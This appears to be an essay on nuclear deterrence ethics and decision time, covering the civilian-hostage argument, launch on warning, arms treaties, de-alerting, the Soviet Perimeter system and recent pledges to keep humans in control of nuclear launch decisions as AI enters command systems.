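A submarine captain might have orders to wait a month after an attack on his country and then, if his government still wants it, destroy the enemy's largest cities. A month is ample time to discover that the attack never happened, so the practical objection, that he might act on a false alarm, almost disappears. The moral objection to killing civilians is as strong as before, and may be stronger, since he would be killing them after long reflection.

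If a country aimed its ICBMs only at missile silos in unpopulated areas, it would not be threatening any city. But if it had to launch them before enemy warheads arrived, a false alarm could still start a nuclear war, so someone with no moral objection to deterrence could reasonably want them off alert.

Many critics of fast launch hold only the practical objection. Bruce Blair valued submarines because they could wait for orders, but the people in the target cities remain under threat while the submarines wait. Shue also treated the two problems separately, and objected to launch on warning as a needless danger for any government whose weapons can survive an attack.

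### Does the danger come from the weapons or from the plans?

Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, replied to Iklé in October 1973 with an article on what he called the mutual hostage relationship, in which each side can destroy the other's population and neither can protect its own. Ted Greenwood and Michael Nacht summarised the exchange in an article that Senator Muskie placed in the Congressional Record (*Counterforce Strategy*, 1974). Panofsky thought Iklé had greatly overstated how rigid American plans were, because an instant, massive attack was far from the only response available. He also thought that it was futile to look for an alternative to deterrence and that neither technology nor strategy could change the mutual hostage relationship.

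The claim about rigidity was largely right. Greenwood and Nacht explained that Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, had used assured destruction to decide how many weapons to buy. It never required a massive response to every nuclear attack. But years of official talk about destroying cities had drawn attention away from other possibilities, which was part of Iklé's complaint.

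Panofsky's larger claim rests on the power of the weapons. One thermonuclear warhead can wreck a city whatever its owner's doctrine, so a population is safe only if its government can destroy or intercept nearly every warhead, which neither superpower could do. In 1976 the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Limited Nuclear War*, a Scientific American article, that Americans and Russians were each other's nuclear hostages, and they listed this among "a few simple facts".

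Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, had shown years earlier that holding an enemy's civilians hostage took more than owning the bomb. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) examined a journalist's claim that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving an attack by such a force. A country in that position cannot hold anyone hostage, even though it has nuclear weapons. To threaten retaliation, it needs weapons that survive an attack, a leader able to give the order, and bombers or missiles that get through the enemy's defences.

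By the 1970s submarines had met those conditions for both superpowers, so Panofsky's description fitted his own time. Wohlstetter attacked the policy that people drew from it, in *Commentary* in 1983 and again in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that for twenty years Western governments had declared that they must threaten to annihilate Soviet society to deter any nuclear attack, even though carrying out the threat would lead to the end of their own.

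He thought this was a poor threat as well as an immoral one. A Soviet leader who fired a few warheads at ships or isolated bases could reasonably doubt that an American president would respond in a way that led to the destruction of New York. Soviet leaders also seemed to value their armed forces more than the lives of bystanders, so a smaller, more likely response against those forces should deter them better. He accused Panofsky of treating a policy choice as a law of physics.

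Panofsky and Wohlstetter were partly answering different questions. Panofsky was right that better plans could not make cities safe, but Wohlstetter was also right that a government chooses whether to threaten them. Britain and France can each destroy the other's cities, and neither could stop such an attack, yet nobody in Lyon feels like a hostage because Britain makes no such threat. The weapons make civilians vulnerable, but the moral objection applies only when someone exploits that vulnerability.

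### A treaty that kept the hostages in place

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred each country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

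Governments might agree to leave their own people undefended, perverse as that seems, because a defence changes the other side's calculations. Suppose a country has *N* warheads, a share *s* of them would survive a surprise attack, and the attacker's defence can stop *I* warheads. Then *sN* − *I* warheads reach the attacker if the country waits out the attack before retaliating, and *N* − *I* if it launches on warning.

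Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, 100 of which would survive a first strike. Those 100 are enough to destroy an undefended attacker's main cities, so the country can wait to see whether an alarm is real. If the attacker has 100 perfect interceptors, however, waiting would leave the country unable to retaliate, while launching on warning would get 900 warheads through. The interceptors would do little to protect the attacker from a full-scale attack, but they would give its opponent a strong reason to fire early.

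A cap on defences does less to preserve decision time for a country with a large submarine force, because more of its warheads would survive an attack. If 600 warheads survived in the example, 500 would still get past 100 interceptors, so the country could take time to decide.

Arms control had set out to make nuclear war less likely, but it now relied on each population remaining exposed. Critics noticed this at once. Greenwood and Nacht reported the complaint that the treaty did little more than codify an immoral relationship. *Is Nuclear Strategy MAD?*, in The Harvard Crimson, said more angrily that Nixon "gave us to the Russians" in return for a hundred million Soviet hostages.

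That overstates what the treaty did, since Nixon had no working shield to give up. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and has been free to build a national missile defence since. More than two decades later, Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, still expected Russia or China to overwhelm American missile defences. This supports Panofsky, but it is not a full test, because the United States built only a few dozen long-range interceptors and did not design them to stop a large Russian attack. The treaty stopped both sides from trying to escape their mutual vulnerability in ways that would have made each of them quicker to fire.

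### Can a threat be wrong if it prevents the act?

Killing a million civilians in revenge would be wrong on almost any moral view. It is harder to say whether a government may threaten to do so if making the threat means it never has to be carried out.

The case against threatening nuclear use starts from intention. Someone who sincerely threatens an act intends to do it if the condition is met, and if the act is wrong, so is being willing to do it. A man who has resolved to murder his neighbour if there is another loud party has already done something wrong, even if there never is one. Germain Grisez, an American Catholic moral philosopher, was among the critics who condemned deterrence on these grounds. His primary question was whether it is right to plan and threaten nuclear use, and preventing such use came second. He observed that people who want to be able to fight and win a nuclear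 war also hope to prevent one, so good aims can't settle whether the means are acceptable.

Defenders can reply that a deterrent intention is unusual because people form it so that they never have to act on it. Kavka argued on this basis that it could be right to intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. But the murderous neighbour's threat may well stop the noise too, so the reply works only if the threat prevents something terrible that nothing milder would prevent. Whether nuclear threats meet that condition is partly a question of fact, and Iklé's doubts about the historical record apply to it.

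In 1983 the American Catholic bishops gave deterrence conditional, temporary acceptance while condemning nearly every use of nuclear weapons. Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant who helped shape his country's nuclear policy, called this combination flawed in both practice and logic in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). In practice, a government that announces it will never fire weakens its own threat, and one that secretly means never to fire still needs thousands of officers who are sincerely prepared to do so. Quinlan chose to keep deterrence and drop the near-total ban on use, which commits him to saying that some nuclear strikes could be justified.

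Sagan makes a similar proposal with stricter limits. He would base deterrence on threats to an enemy's armed forces and leaders, using conventional weapons wherever they would suffice and otherwise the lowest possible nuclear yield. He would rule out attacks on civilians even in reprisal for attacks on one's own civilians, use nuclear threats only to deter nuclear attacks, and work in good faith towards disarmament. A critic told him privately that reducing collateral damage would weaken deterrence. Sagan answered that if a government relies on civilian deaths to deter, those deaths are no longer collateral damage and the attack is illegal.

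That answer rules out a common evasion, in which planners target a factory but rely on the danger to the surrounding city for deterrence. Sagan's proposal eases the moral objection but makes the practical problem of speed somewhat worse. He admits that threatening missiles can encourage an enemy to fire first and that threatening leaders can make them fear a decapitating strike. A leader who expects to die in the opening minutes has good reason to decide quickly, or to let someone else fire if he is killed. Sagan prefers those risks to a threat against cities that an enemy might take for a bluff.

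### Iklé's three remedies

Iklé wanted missile defences, accurate weapons and an end to prompt nuclear retaliation. Only missile defence could free the civilian hostages, since it would protect them whatever the enemy intended. Ronald Reagan made the same appeal in the 1980s when he asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. Shue mocked the whole programme as a plan "to rescue nuclear war from immorality", first with the most moral offensive weapons that money could buy and then with a missile shield.

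Missile defences may work better against a small arsenal. Sagan thinks even moderately effective defences could limit the damage from a North Korean attack, especially if American strikes had already destroyed some of the missiles. The reasoning behind the ABM Treaty then applies to North Korea, whose leader might conclude that his few missiles are useless unless he fires them first.

The best time to hit a long-range missile is the boost phase, while its engines are still burning. The missile is bright and relatively slow, and has not yet released its warheads or decoys, but this phase is very short. Suppose a solid-fuelled missile burns for 180 seconds and the defence needs 50 seconds to detect it and establish its course. An interceptor 500 kilometres away that averages five kilometres a second needs another 100 seconds to reach it. That leaves 30 seconds for people to confirm the threat,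 decide and send the order. If the interceptor is 600 kilometres away, they have only 10 seconds.

The current American programme, Golden Dome, includes this kind of defence. The executive order that launched it in January 2025 called for interceptors in space that could strike missiles during boost, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden. No president could usefully take part in the decision to fire them. Officers would need authority in advance, or software would have to fire within limits they had set. The programme would therefore add a decision that must be made even faster than the hasty ones it is meant to protect civilians from.

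Delegating the decision to fire is easier to defend for interceptors than for nuclear missiles, because an interceptor fired at a false alarm is usually just wasted, while a nuclear missile destroys a city. But a civilian space rocket can look much like an ICBM in its first minutes, and an interceptor fired at one by mistake could kill a crew. In a crisis, an enemy who sees hundreds of interceptors launch might also be unsure of their purpose.

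Greater accuracy can change whom a nuclear threat is against. A missile that lands ten times closer to a hardened target can destroy it with about a thousandth of the yield, because a warhead needs about a thousand times the energy for its blast to reach ten times as far. Wohlstetter built much of his case on this relationship and hoped conventional warheads could take over many nuclear tasks. Accuracy has since improved. According to Sagan, an early American submarine missile would have exploded more than a mile from its target half the time. The United States now has a far more accurate bomb whose yield crews can reduce to a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

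Many military targets lie in or near cities, and nobody can promise that a small nuclear exchange would stay small. Greenwood and Nacht recorded the reply that it still matters a great deal whether thousands or hundreds of millions die. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer accurate weapons if war comes, but it is little help in judging whether those weapons make war more likely.

Accuracy has a serious drawback, because a missile that can hit a silo gives the silo's owner a reason to launch early. Panofsky recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that people had recognised from the beginning that fixed silos would become vulnerable once the other side had enough accurate warheads. By 1974 critics were warning that better accuracy could push both countries into launch on warning. Their opponents answered that submarines would survive, and that dust and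 debris from the first explosions might destroy or deflect the warheads that followed. Both points reduce the danger of an early launch, but only if the government deciding whether to launch believes them.

Ending prompt retaliation is the most convincing of the three because it directly gives leaders more time to decide and requires no new technology. A country with a second-strike force loses little by waiting, and its leaders gain time to ask whether a nuclear reply makes sense. Sagan describes an Obama-era war game in which Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO base in the Baltics. One group of officials chose a conventional strike on Russian forces, while another chose nuclear strikes on Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. An hour of discussion could plausibly affect which of those plans a president adopts.

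Waiting also reduces the danger from the irrational leaders who worried Churchill. Sagan thinks deterrence can survive such a leader if colleagues and institutions restrain him, but fears that Russia and North Korea lack these restraints. He credits James Mattis, as defense secretary, with delaying some of President Trump's rashest military orders. Officials who have days or weeks can delay an order, but they have little chance to do so in the few minutes that launch on warning allows.

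To wait safely, a government needs plenty of weapons that would survive an attack. But in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Extortionist's Doctrine*, Elaine Scarry argues that a large second-strike arsenal looks to an opponent like preparation for a first strike. This is most true of accurate missiles that can destroy silos. A modest number of submarine missiles that can't destroy silos is less alarming, but those missiles are best suited to destroying cities. The force that gives leaders the most time may therefore be the one that most plainly holds civilians hostage. De-alerting doesn't remove the threat to civilians either, since a missile that takes a day to launch can still be aimed at a city such as Moscow.

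### Does the argument reach autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon endangers civilians for some of the reasons Iklé gave. Its software may mistake a family's truck for a military one, the operator may have no time to stop the attack, and the family had no say. But nobody is threatening the family. The commander gains nothing from having them near the target and would usually prefer them elsewhere. They are at risk from a mistake, as the passengers on Iran Air 655 were. Calling them hostages confuses a careless or unlucky killing with a deliberate threat.

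Civilians can be held hostage even by a small weapon if its owner uses it to threaten. Suppose an army surrounds a town with guns that automatically return fire at the source of any shell, and announces that it will not turn them off, whatever the fighters inside do. Although the guns would behave the same way in either case, the townspeople are hostages if the army wants the fighters to stop for fear of what will happen to their neighbours, and bystanders in great danger if it only wants to destroy the fighters' mortars.

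A swarm, meaning a large group of drones that coordinate their actions, could hold a whole city hostage. A government might station thousands of armed drones within reach of a neighbour's capital and threaten to have them hunt people in the streets if the neighbour crosses a certain line. If the city could not stop the drones, its residents would be in much the same position as people under a nuclear threat. Piloted bombers could pose that threat too, but autonomous drones would not require the government to recruit thousands of pilots, any of whom might refuse.

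Iklé's argument would apply most fully to automated nuclear retaliation. Greenwood and Nacht described an extreme form of launch on warning in which signals from satellites or radars would launch the missiles without human intervention. The Soviet Perimeter system was partly automated, and most accounts say it kept officers in the launch process. If a fully automatic system were aimed at cities, civilians would be its targets, and their safety would also depend on sensors as fallible as the ones that registered sunlight as missiles in 1983.

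Such a system would also remove the chance that a president who has threatened to destroy an enemy's cities will decide, when the time comes, that there is no point in doing it. That chance has always softened deterrence. An agreement to keep a person in the launch decision would preserve this chance of mercy, even though the missiles would still threaten the same people.

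## Have nuclear agreements given leaders more time or kept people in charge?

No treaty requires a government to keep a person in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The agreements that Washington and Moscow reached during and after the Cold War mostly limited missiles and warheads or set up ways to exchange messages, but several also affected how long a leader would have to decide. More recently, governments have begun to promise that people will stay in charge.

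### Missiles ten minutes away

In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany. A ballistic missile on its lowest-energy path takes about √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to fly a distance *R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *R* is small compared with the size of the earth. The Pershing II had a range of about 1,800 kilometres, so it could fly that far in about ten minutes. American officials said it could not reach Moscow. Soviet officials thought it could, and much of the western Soviet Union was within range either way.

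Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, including every Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20s that threatened Western Europe. The ban lasted 31 years, and no other agreement has dealt so directly with missile flight times.

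The gain in decision time is less clear, because American submarines could still fire from about 15 minutes away. If everything other than the leader's deliberation takes 12 or 13 minutes, as the more optimistic American estimates imply, removing the Pershings gave a Soviet leader two or three minutes to decide instead of none. If the other steps take 20 minutes, as on Blair's slower schedule, he still had no time. The treaty probably helped more by giving officials a few more minutes to reach a bunker or hand over command, so they had less reason to fear that a first strike would leave nobody able to reply.

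The United States left the treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile that broke it, which Russia denied. Both countries have since been free to build and station these weapons. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after leaving, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles first, and by the end of that year it had announced that the Oreshnik was in service in Belarus. Berlin is roughly 1,000 kilometres from there, a flight of seven and a half minutes by the same formula. The Oreshnik that hit Dnipro carried no nuclear warhead, but Russia says the missile can carry one, and nobody watching an Oreshnik on radar could tell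 whether it did.

Cruise missiles shorten warning by flying low. A subsonic one would need about two hours to fly 1,800 kilometres, but a ground radar may not see it until the last few minutes, so the long flight gives leaders more time only if somebody detects the missile early.

### Many warheads in one silo

In January 1993 George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. When both sides have such missiles, each has a strong reason to fire before its own are hit. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five silos. If each of those silos also holds a ten-warhead missile, the attacker has used ten warheads to eliminate fifty. When every missile carries a single warhead, the attacker uses two to eliminate one and ends up worse off.

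START II never came into force. The US Senate approved it in 1996, but the Russian parliament did so only in 2000, with conditions that depended on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia abandoned START II in June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect. The United States went ahead with its side of START II anyway and by 2014 had cut its silo missiles to one warhead each. Russia kept its multiple-warhead missiles and built new ones.

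None of this lengthened the time between warning and launch. The American cuts did reduce what an attacker would gain by hitting American silos, and so what a president would lose by waiting. They also reduced the threat that American silo-based missiles pose to Russian silos. But a president who still thinks those missiles must be launched before they are destroyed has the same few minutes to decide as before.

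New START, in force from 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads but let each choose how many to put on each missile and how ready to keep them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing binding has replaced it, so neither country now has to limit its long-range nuclear forces. Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control and then failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. Kimball campaigns for such talks, and others may judge the administration's efforts more kindly.

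Nuclear forces have not yet grown much. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers. China has an estimated 550, including silos that are still empty, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Kimball proposes that all five countries freeze their launchers at these numbers, which satellites could check fairly easily. The freeze would be useful, but it would still let the United States put extra warheads back on its silo missiles, the change most likely to make leaders hurry.

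### Eight days in 1991

On 27 September 1991, about a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that American bombers and 450 older Minuteman II missiles would come off alert immediately. The missiles were already due for retirement. Gorbachev responded on 5 October that the Soviet Union would also take its bombers off alert and keep their nuclear weapons in storage. It would also take 503 land-based missiles off alert, 134 of which carried several warheads.

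Both governments acted without signing a treaty or waiting for one. They later scrapped the missiles, so the missiles never returned to alert. American bombers were still off round-the-clock alert three decades later. Their crews, who could once have taken off within minutes, now needed hours to load weapons and get ready.

The stand-down gave leaders less extra time to decide than one might expect from the number of weapons involved. Commanders could always recall a bomber, so bombers had never forced a quick and final decision, and the missiles that might force one stayed on alert unless they were already due for retirement. The episode is more valuable as evidence that a stand-down is practical. American crews disabled hundreds of missiles within days of a presidential order, and the other side responded in kind before anyone had worked out how to verify the changes.

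### Messages, notices and a centre that never opened

A second group of agreements was meant to stop each side misreading the other.

| Measure | What changed | How long it has lasted | Did decision time grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct teletype link let the two leaders exchange written messages quickly | Still exists, on newer equipment | Yes in a crisis lasting hours; hardly at all during a missile alarm |
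| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Each side undertook to report nuclear accidents, and unidentified objects on its warning screens, that could lead to war | Still in force | Only if the report arrives in time and the other side believes it |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, with the launch and impact areas | Russia said in 2023 that it would continue | Yes, for alarms caused by tests |
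| Joint warning centre, 2000 | Nothing in practice; officers would have shared warning data in Moscow | Never opened | No |

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one long message from Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to receive and translate into English. The hotline greatly reduced that delay. Lyndon Johnson used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain to Moscow why American warships were moving in the Mediterranean. Such messages can help a lot in a crisis that lasts several days. But someone has to write and translate them and get an answer, and an American president facing an ICBM alarm may have only seven minutes to decide.

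Reassuring messages are also hard to trust, because a government that had launched an attack would say the same thing. The 1988 notifications arrive before any alarm, so they are the most useful of the four.

In March 1980, Soviet submarines test-fired missiles toward Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The 1971 agreement did not require advance notice of these tests, because it covered only launches that would go beyond national territory in the direction of the other country. The 1988 agreement would have required the Soviet Union to announce them, and the Americans might then have needed less than five minutes to work out what they were seeing. But the 1988 agreement did not cover the Norwegian rocket of 1995, because it was a research rocket from a third country.

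Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed on the joint warning centre in June 2000. Russian and American officers would have sat in one building in Moscow and shared satellite and radar data on missile launches almost as it came in. Russian officers had already joined American ones at a temporary version of the centre in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, when people feared that old software would misread the date. The permanent centre stalled over disputes about taxes and about who would pay if something went wrong during construction.

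It might have given leaders more time, particularly in Russia, whose warning satellites were in poor shape. A Russian officer with one doubtful signal could have asked what the Americans saw. He would have had to consider that they might be lying, but inventing consistent satellite data within a minute is much harder than sending a reassuring message.

India and Pakistan's 2005 agreement has a similar gap. It requires them to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but not cruise missile tests. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. It killed nobody, and India took two days to admit the mistake in public.

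### The case for taking missiles off alert

Notices and hotlines help people work faster in the time they have, while de-alerting would give them more time. Blair made the best-known case for de-alerting with Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University in the November 1997 issue of *Scientific American*.

They argued that after the Cold War a deliberate surprise attack had become very unlikely, but a mistaken launch had not, because both countries still kept thousands of warheads ready to launch within minutes. Russia's position had also worsened. Most of its missile submarines were in port and most of its mobile missiles were in their garages, where an American attack could destroy them, and its warning network was decaying. Russian commanders therefore depended more on launching quickly, with less reliable information. They concluded that keeping accurate American missiles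 on alert was making Americans less safe, because it gave Russia a reason to hurry.

If missiles physically cannot leave their silos for hours or days, a false alarm cannot lead to their launch, even if the president believes it. Barrett and colleagues' model assumes that the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. With an average of two minutes, only about one alarm in three million would still be unresolved after half an hour. The real distribution surely has a longer tail, but few alarms would remain unresolved for more than a day.

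The three authors wanted the United States to go first, as Bush had done, and to start with the weapons Russia feared most. Crews would lock open the switches that ignite the silo missiles' motors, as they had with the Minuteman IIs in 1991. The warheads best suited to destroying Russian silos would go into storage. About 600 American warheads would remain safe on submarines at sea, more than enough to deter anybody. Russia would then have a reason to take similar steps and an example to follow. Other writers have proposed removing guidance units or batteries, or piling heavy barriers on the silo lids.

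The most serious objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could start a race to put them back on. Each side would fear that the other was ahead, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike before the other was ready. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review rejected lower alert rates largely for this reason.

The danger of a race to put missiles back on alert depends on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose each side has 400 silo missiles off alert and can restore 20 an hour. A side with a five-hour head start would have 100 missiles ready. If each missile carries one warhead and destroying a silo takes two, that side could destroy at most 50 of the other's 400 silos, and would use all its ready missiles to do it. If each missile carries ten warheads, it could destroy all 400.

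So de-alerting and START II belonged together. A head start in returning missiles to alert is worth very little against single-warhead missiles, and even less if the victim has submarines at sea that can retaliate. The objection that de-alerting could lead to a race to re-alert is strong when the missiles carry many warheads and the opponent's submarines stay in port. Advocates of de-alerting also reply that the present arrangement is a race too, one the two sides would run in minutes instead of hours, with much less chance for anyone to call it off. I find no good answer to that in the objectors' case when both sides have secure submarines.

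A president might also leave the missiles exposed by delaying their restoration for fear of alarming the enemy. This would matter a great deal for a country that relied on its silos, but much less for the United States.

Critics also point out that compliance is hard to verify. Satellite images cannot show whether someone has locked a switch at the bottom of a silo, and no navy will let inspectors visit a submarine on patrol. Advocates can answer by choosing methods that are easier to see and slower to reverse, such as the barriers on silo lids, which take heavy machinery to remove. They can also argue that a small violation may gain little. In the example above, a government that secretly kept 20 single-warhead missiles ready could destroy ten silos out of 400. Small violations only become dangerous when the missiles carry many warheads or the other side has few weapons that would survive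 an attack.

Governments have mostly moved away from giving leaders more time. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states with launch-on-warning postures appear to be holding on to them more firmly. They quote Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, who put China's reaction time at "within a few minutes" and said the country could retaliate before enemy weapons landed. Every year since 1998, India has asked the UN General Assembly to support de-alerting. But it also stores some of its newer missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to keep the warheads attached, and Su and colleagues note that some analysts see this as a step towards launch on warning.

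### A promise that took ten seconds to undo

In January 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin promised that by the end of May they would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. American crews gave some missiles coordinates in the open ocean and left others with no target. Clinton often told audiences afterwards that no Russian missiles pointed at American children.

The wartime targets stayed in the computers, and Blair reported that crews could restore them in about ten seconds. Restoring them would delay a launch by even less than that, because a launch order tells the crews which war plan to carry out, and they would choose the targets while doing things they had to do anyway. The missiles stayed fuelled and ready, the warning systems worked as before, and neither side could check what the other had loaded.

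The pledge had one modest benefit in that an American missile launched by accident would probably have landed in the sea. Blair thought a Russian missile fired without authority would revert to its old target, leaving Americans without the same protection.

### The Soviet machine for waiting

The Soviet Union dealt with short warning in another way, by automating part of the decision. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand in the West, entered service in January 1985. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it, later described how it operated.

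A senior official would switch the system on during a crisis. It would then monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it found them, it would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and nothing further happened for probably 15 minutes to an hour, it would shut itself down, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. If the links had failed, it would pass launch authority to the duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

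Soviet insiders disagree about whether those officers were needed. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that the system could launch everything automatically. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the same year that the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Later accounts, including Podvig's, mostly describe the officers as part of the system. That seems more likely, but no outsider has been able to inspect it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still working.

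Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could turn it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could hardly have deterred the Americans, which fits the idea that its main purpose was to calm Soviet leaders. A fair judgment of the machine's part in the decision would also consider that it may have given people more time to decide.

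The danger comes after the system is turned on. If communications then failed at the wrong moment, a few officers underground could have to decide whether to destroy another country. They would have the authority to do so but almost no information about what was happening outside.

No agreement limits Perimeter, but the INF Treaty may have helped protect it. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, warned in 2018 that Perimeter might stop being effective once the United States left the treaty. Missiles with very short flight times could disrupt Perimeter before it could trigger a retaliatory strike, and a leader who no longer trusted it would lose his reason to wait before launching.

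### Promises to keep people in charge

Governments have started to promise human control because militaries are adding artificial intelligence to the systems that collect warnings and pass on orders. France, Britain and the United States made the first notable promise in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the NPT, saying they would maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024.

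The promises differ in how much they cover. The 2022 wording includes the actions that inform a decision, so it arguably reaches the software that sorts satellite data. The Biden-Xi wording covers only the decision. American legislation from 2024 covers what happens after the decision. According to Kimball, it commits the US to a policy that people must take deliberate steps to carry out a president's orders, whatever AI the military adds. That would stop a machine from launching missiles on its own, but it wouldn't prevent a president from ordering a launch on a machine's advice.

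More governments have since made similar statements. In its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases when informing and carrying out the president's decisions. Russia told the same conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces and would continue to do so. In October 2026 an Indian representative told a UN meeting that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

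The nuclear weapon states' agreement on human control has not extended to a rule proposed by other countries. In 2025, six states, including Mexico and Austria, put forward a General Assembly resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China must have abstained, since RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) records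 that every nuclear weapon state either abstained or voted no.

France, Britain and the United States opposed a resolution that made a demand very similar to their own promise to keep humans in control. The resolution covered whole command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines explaining how they would keep that control. My guess is that these governments were happy to make the promise but unwilling to let anyone else define it or ask for evidence that they were keeping it.

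On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal talks on military AI more generally. Russia and the United States voted against that too, and Kimball describes the talks so far as inconclusive. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

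### A person in charge with two minutes to spare

Suppose a submarine fires at Washington from close range. Software combines the satellite and radar signals and reports that an attack is 96% likely. It offers three responses and recommends one. An officer reads the report and the options to the president, who has two minutes to decide. The president picks the recommended response, an officer sends the order, and crews turn their keys.

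People took part at every stage and the president had full legal authority, so a government could truthfully say it had kept a human in the loop. But the president could not check the 96% figure and had no time to ask whether a fourth response would have been better. If the figure was wrong, having a person there would have made a difference only through stubbornness or luck.

Software that merges separate readings into one figure could remove the comparison with raw sensor data that exposed the false alarms of 1980, unless its designers keep those readings visible. Kimball also fears that commanders will receive machine-generated lists of options, and he cites Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, on the false confidence that a tidy combined picture can create. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to its mission of analysing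 large streams of data. The early part of the imagined case is therefore no longer far-fetched, though this doesn't mean that software is advising anyone to launch.

The existing promises do not specify what the president should be able to do in those two minutes. Su and colleagues point out that states have never said which actions must remain under human control, and that they mean different things by the term. In talks on conventional weapons, Russia has objected even to discussing degrees of human involvement. The United States prefers to talk about human judgement.

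Kimball suggests firmer rules. Early-warning software would have no physical connection to the systems that can launch missiles, and nobody would use AI to choose nuclear targets. Command systems would automatically block any step towards nuclear use that lacked human approval. Governments would also report regularly to an expert body on the tools they use and undergo independent audits.

These rules would keep a machine from acting alone, and some would limit its influence on the person who acts, but none would give that person more time. Kimball's older proposal, to move away from prompt retaliation, would. If a government promised never to launch before a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack, its leader would have a chance to exercise the control the government claims he has. For a country with enough submarines at sea, that promise would do more for human control than any rule requiring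 a human in the loop.

Leaders in South Asia may have less than a few minutes to decide how to respond to an attack. In May 2025, during a short war with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos missiles at Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that his government had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and he had reason to make the attack sound reckless. Su and colleagues still think that having so little time gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. Pakistan had already endorsed an international declaration in 2024 that called for human control over nuclear decisions.

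## Can non-proliferation keep fast weapons from spreading?

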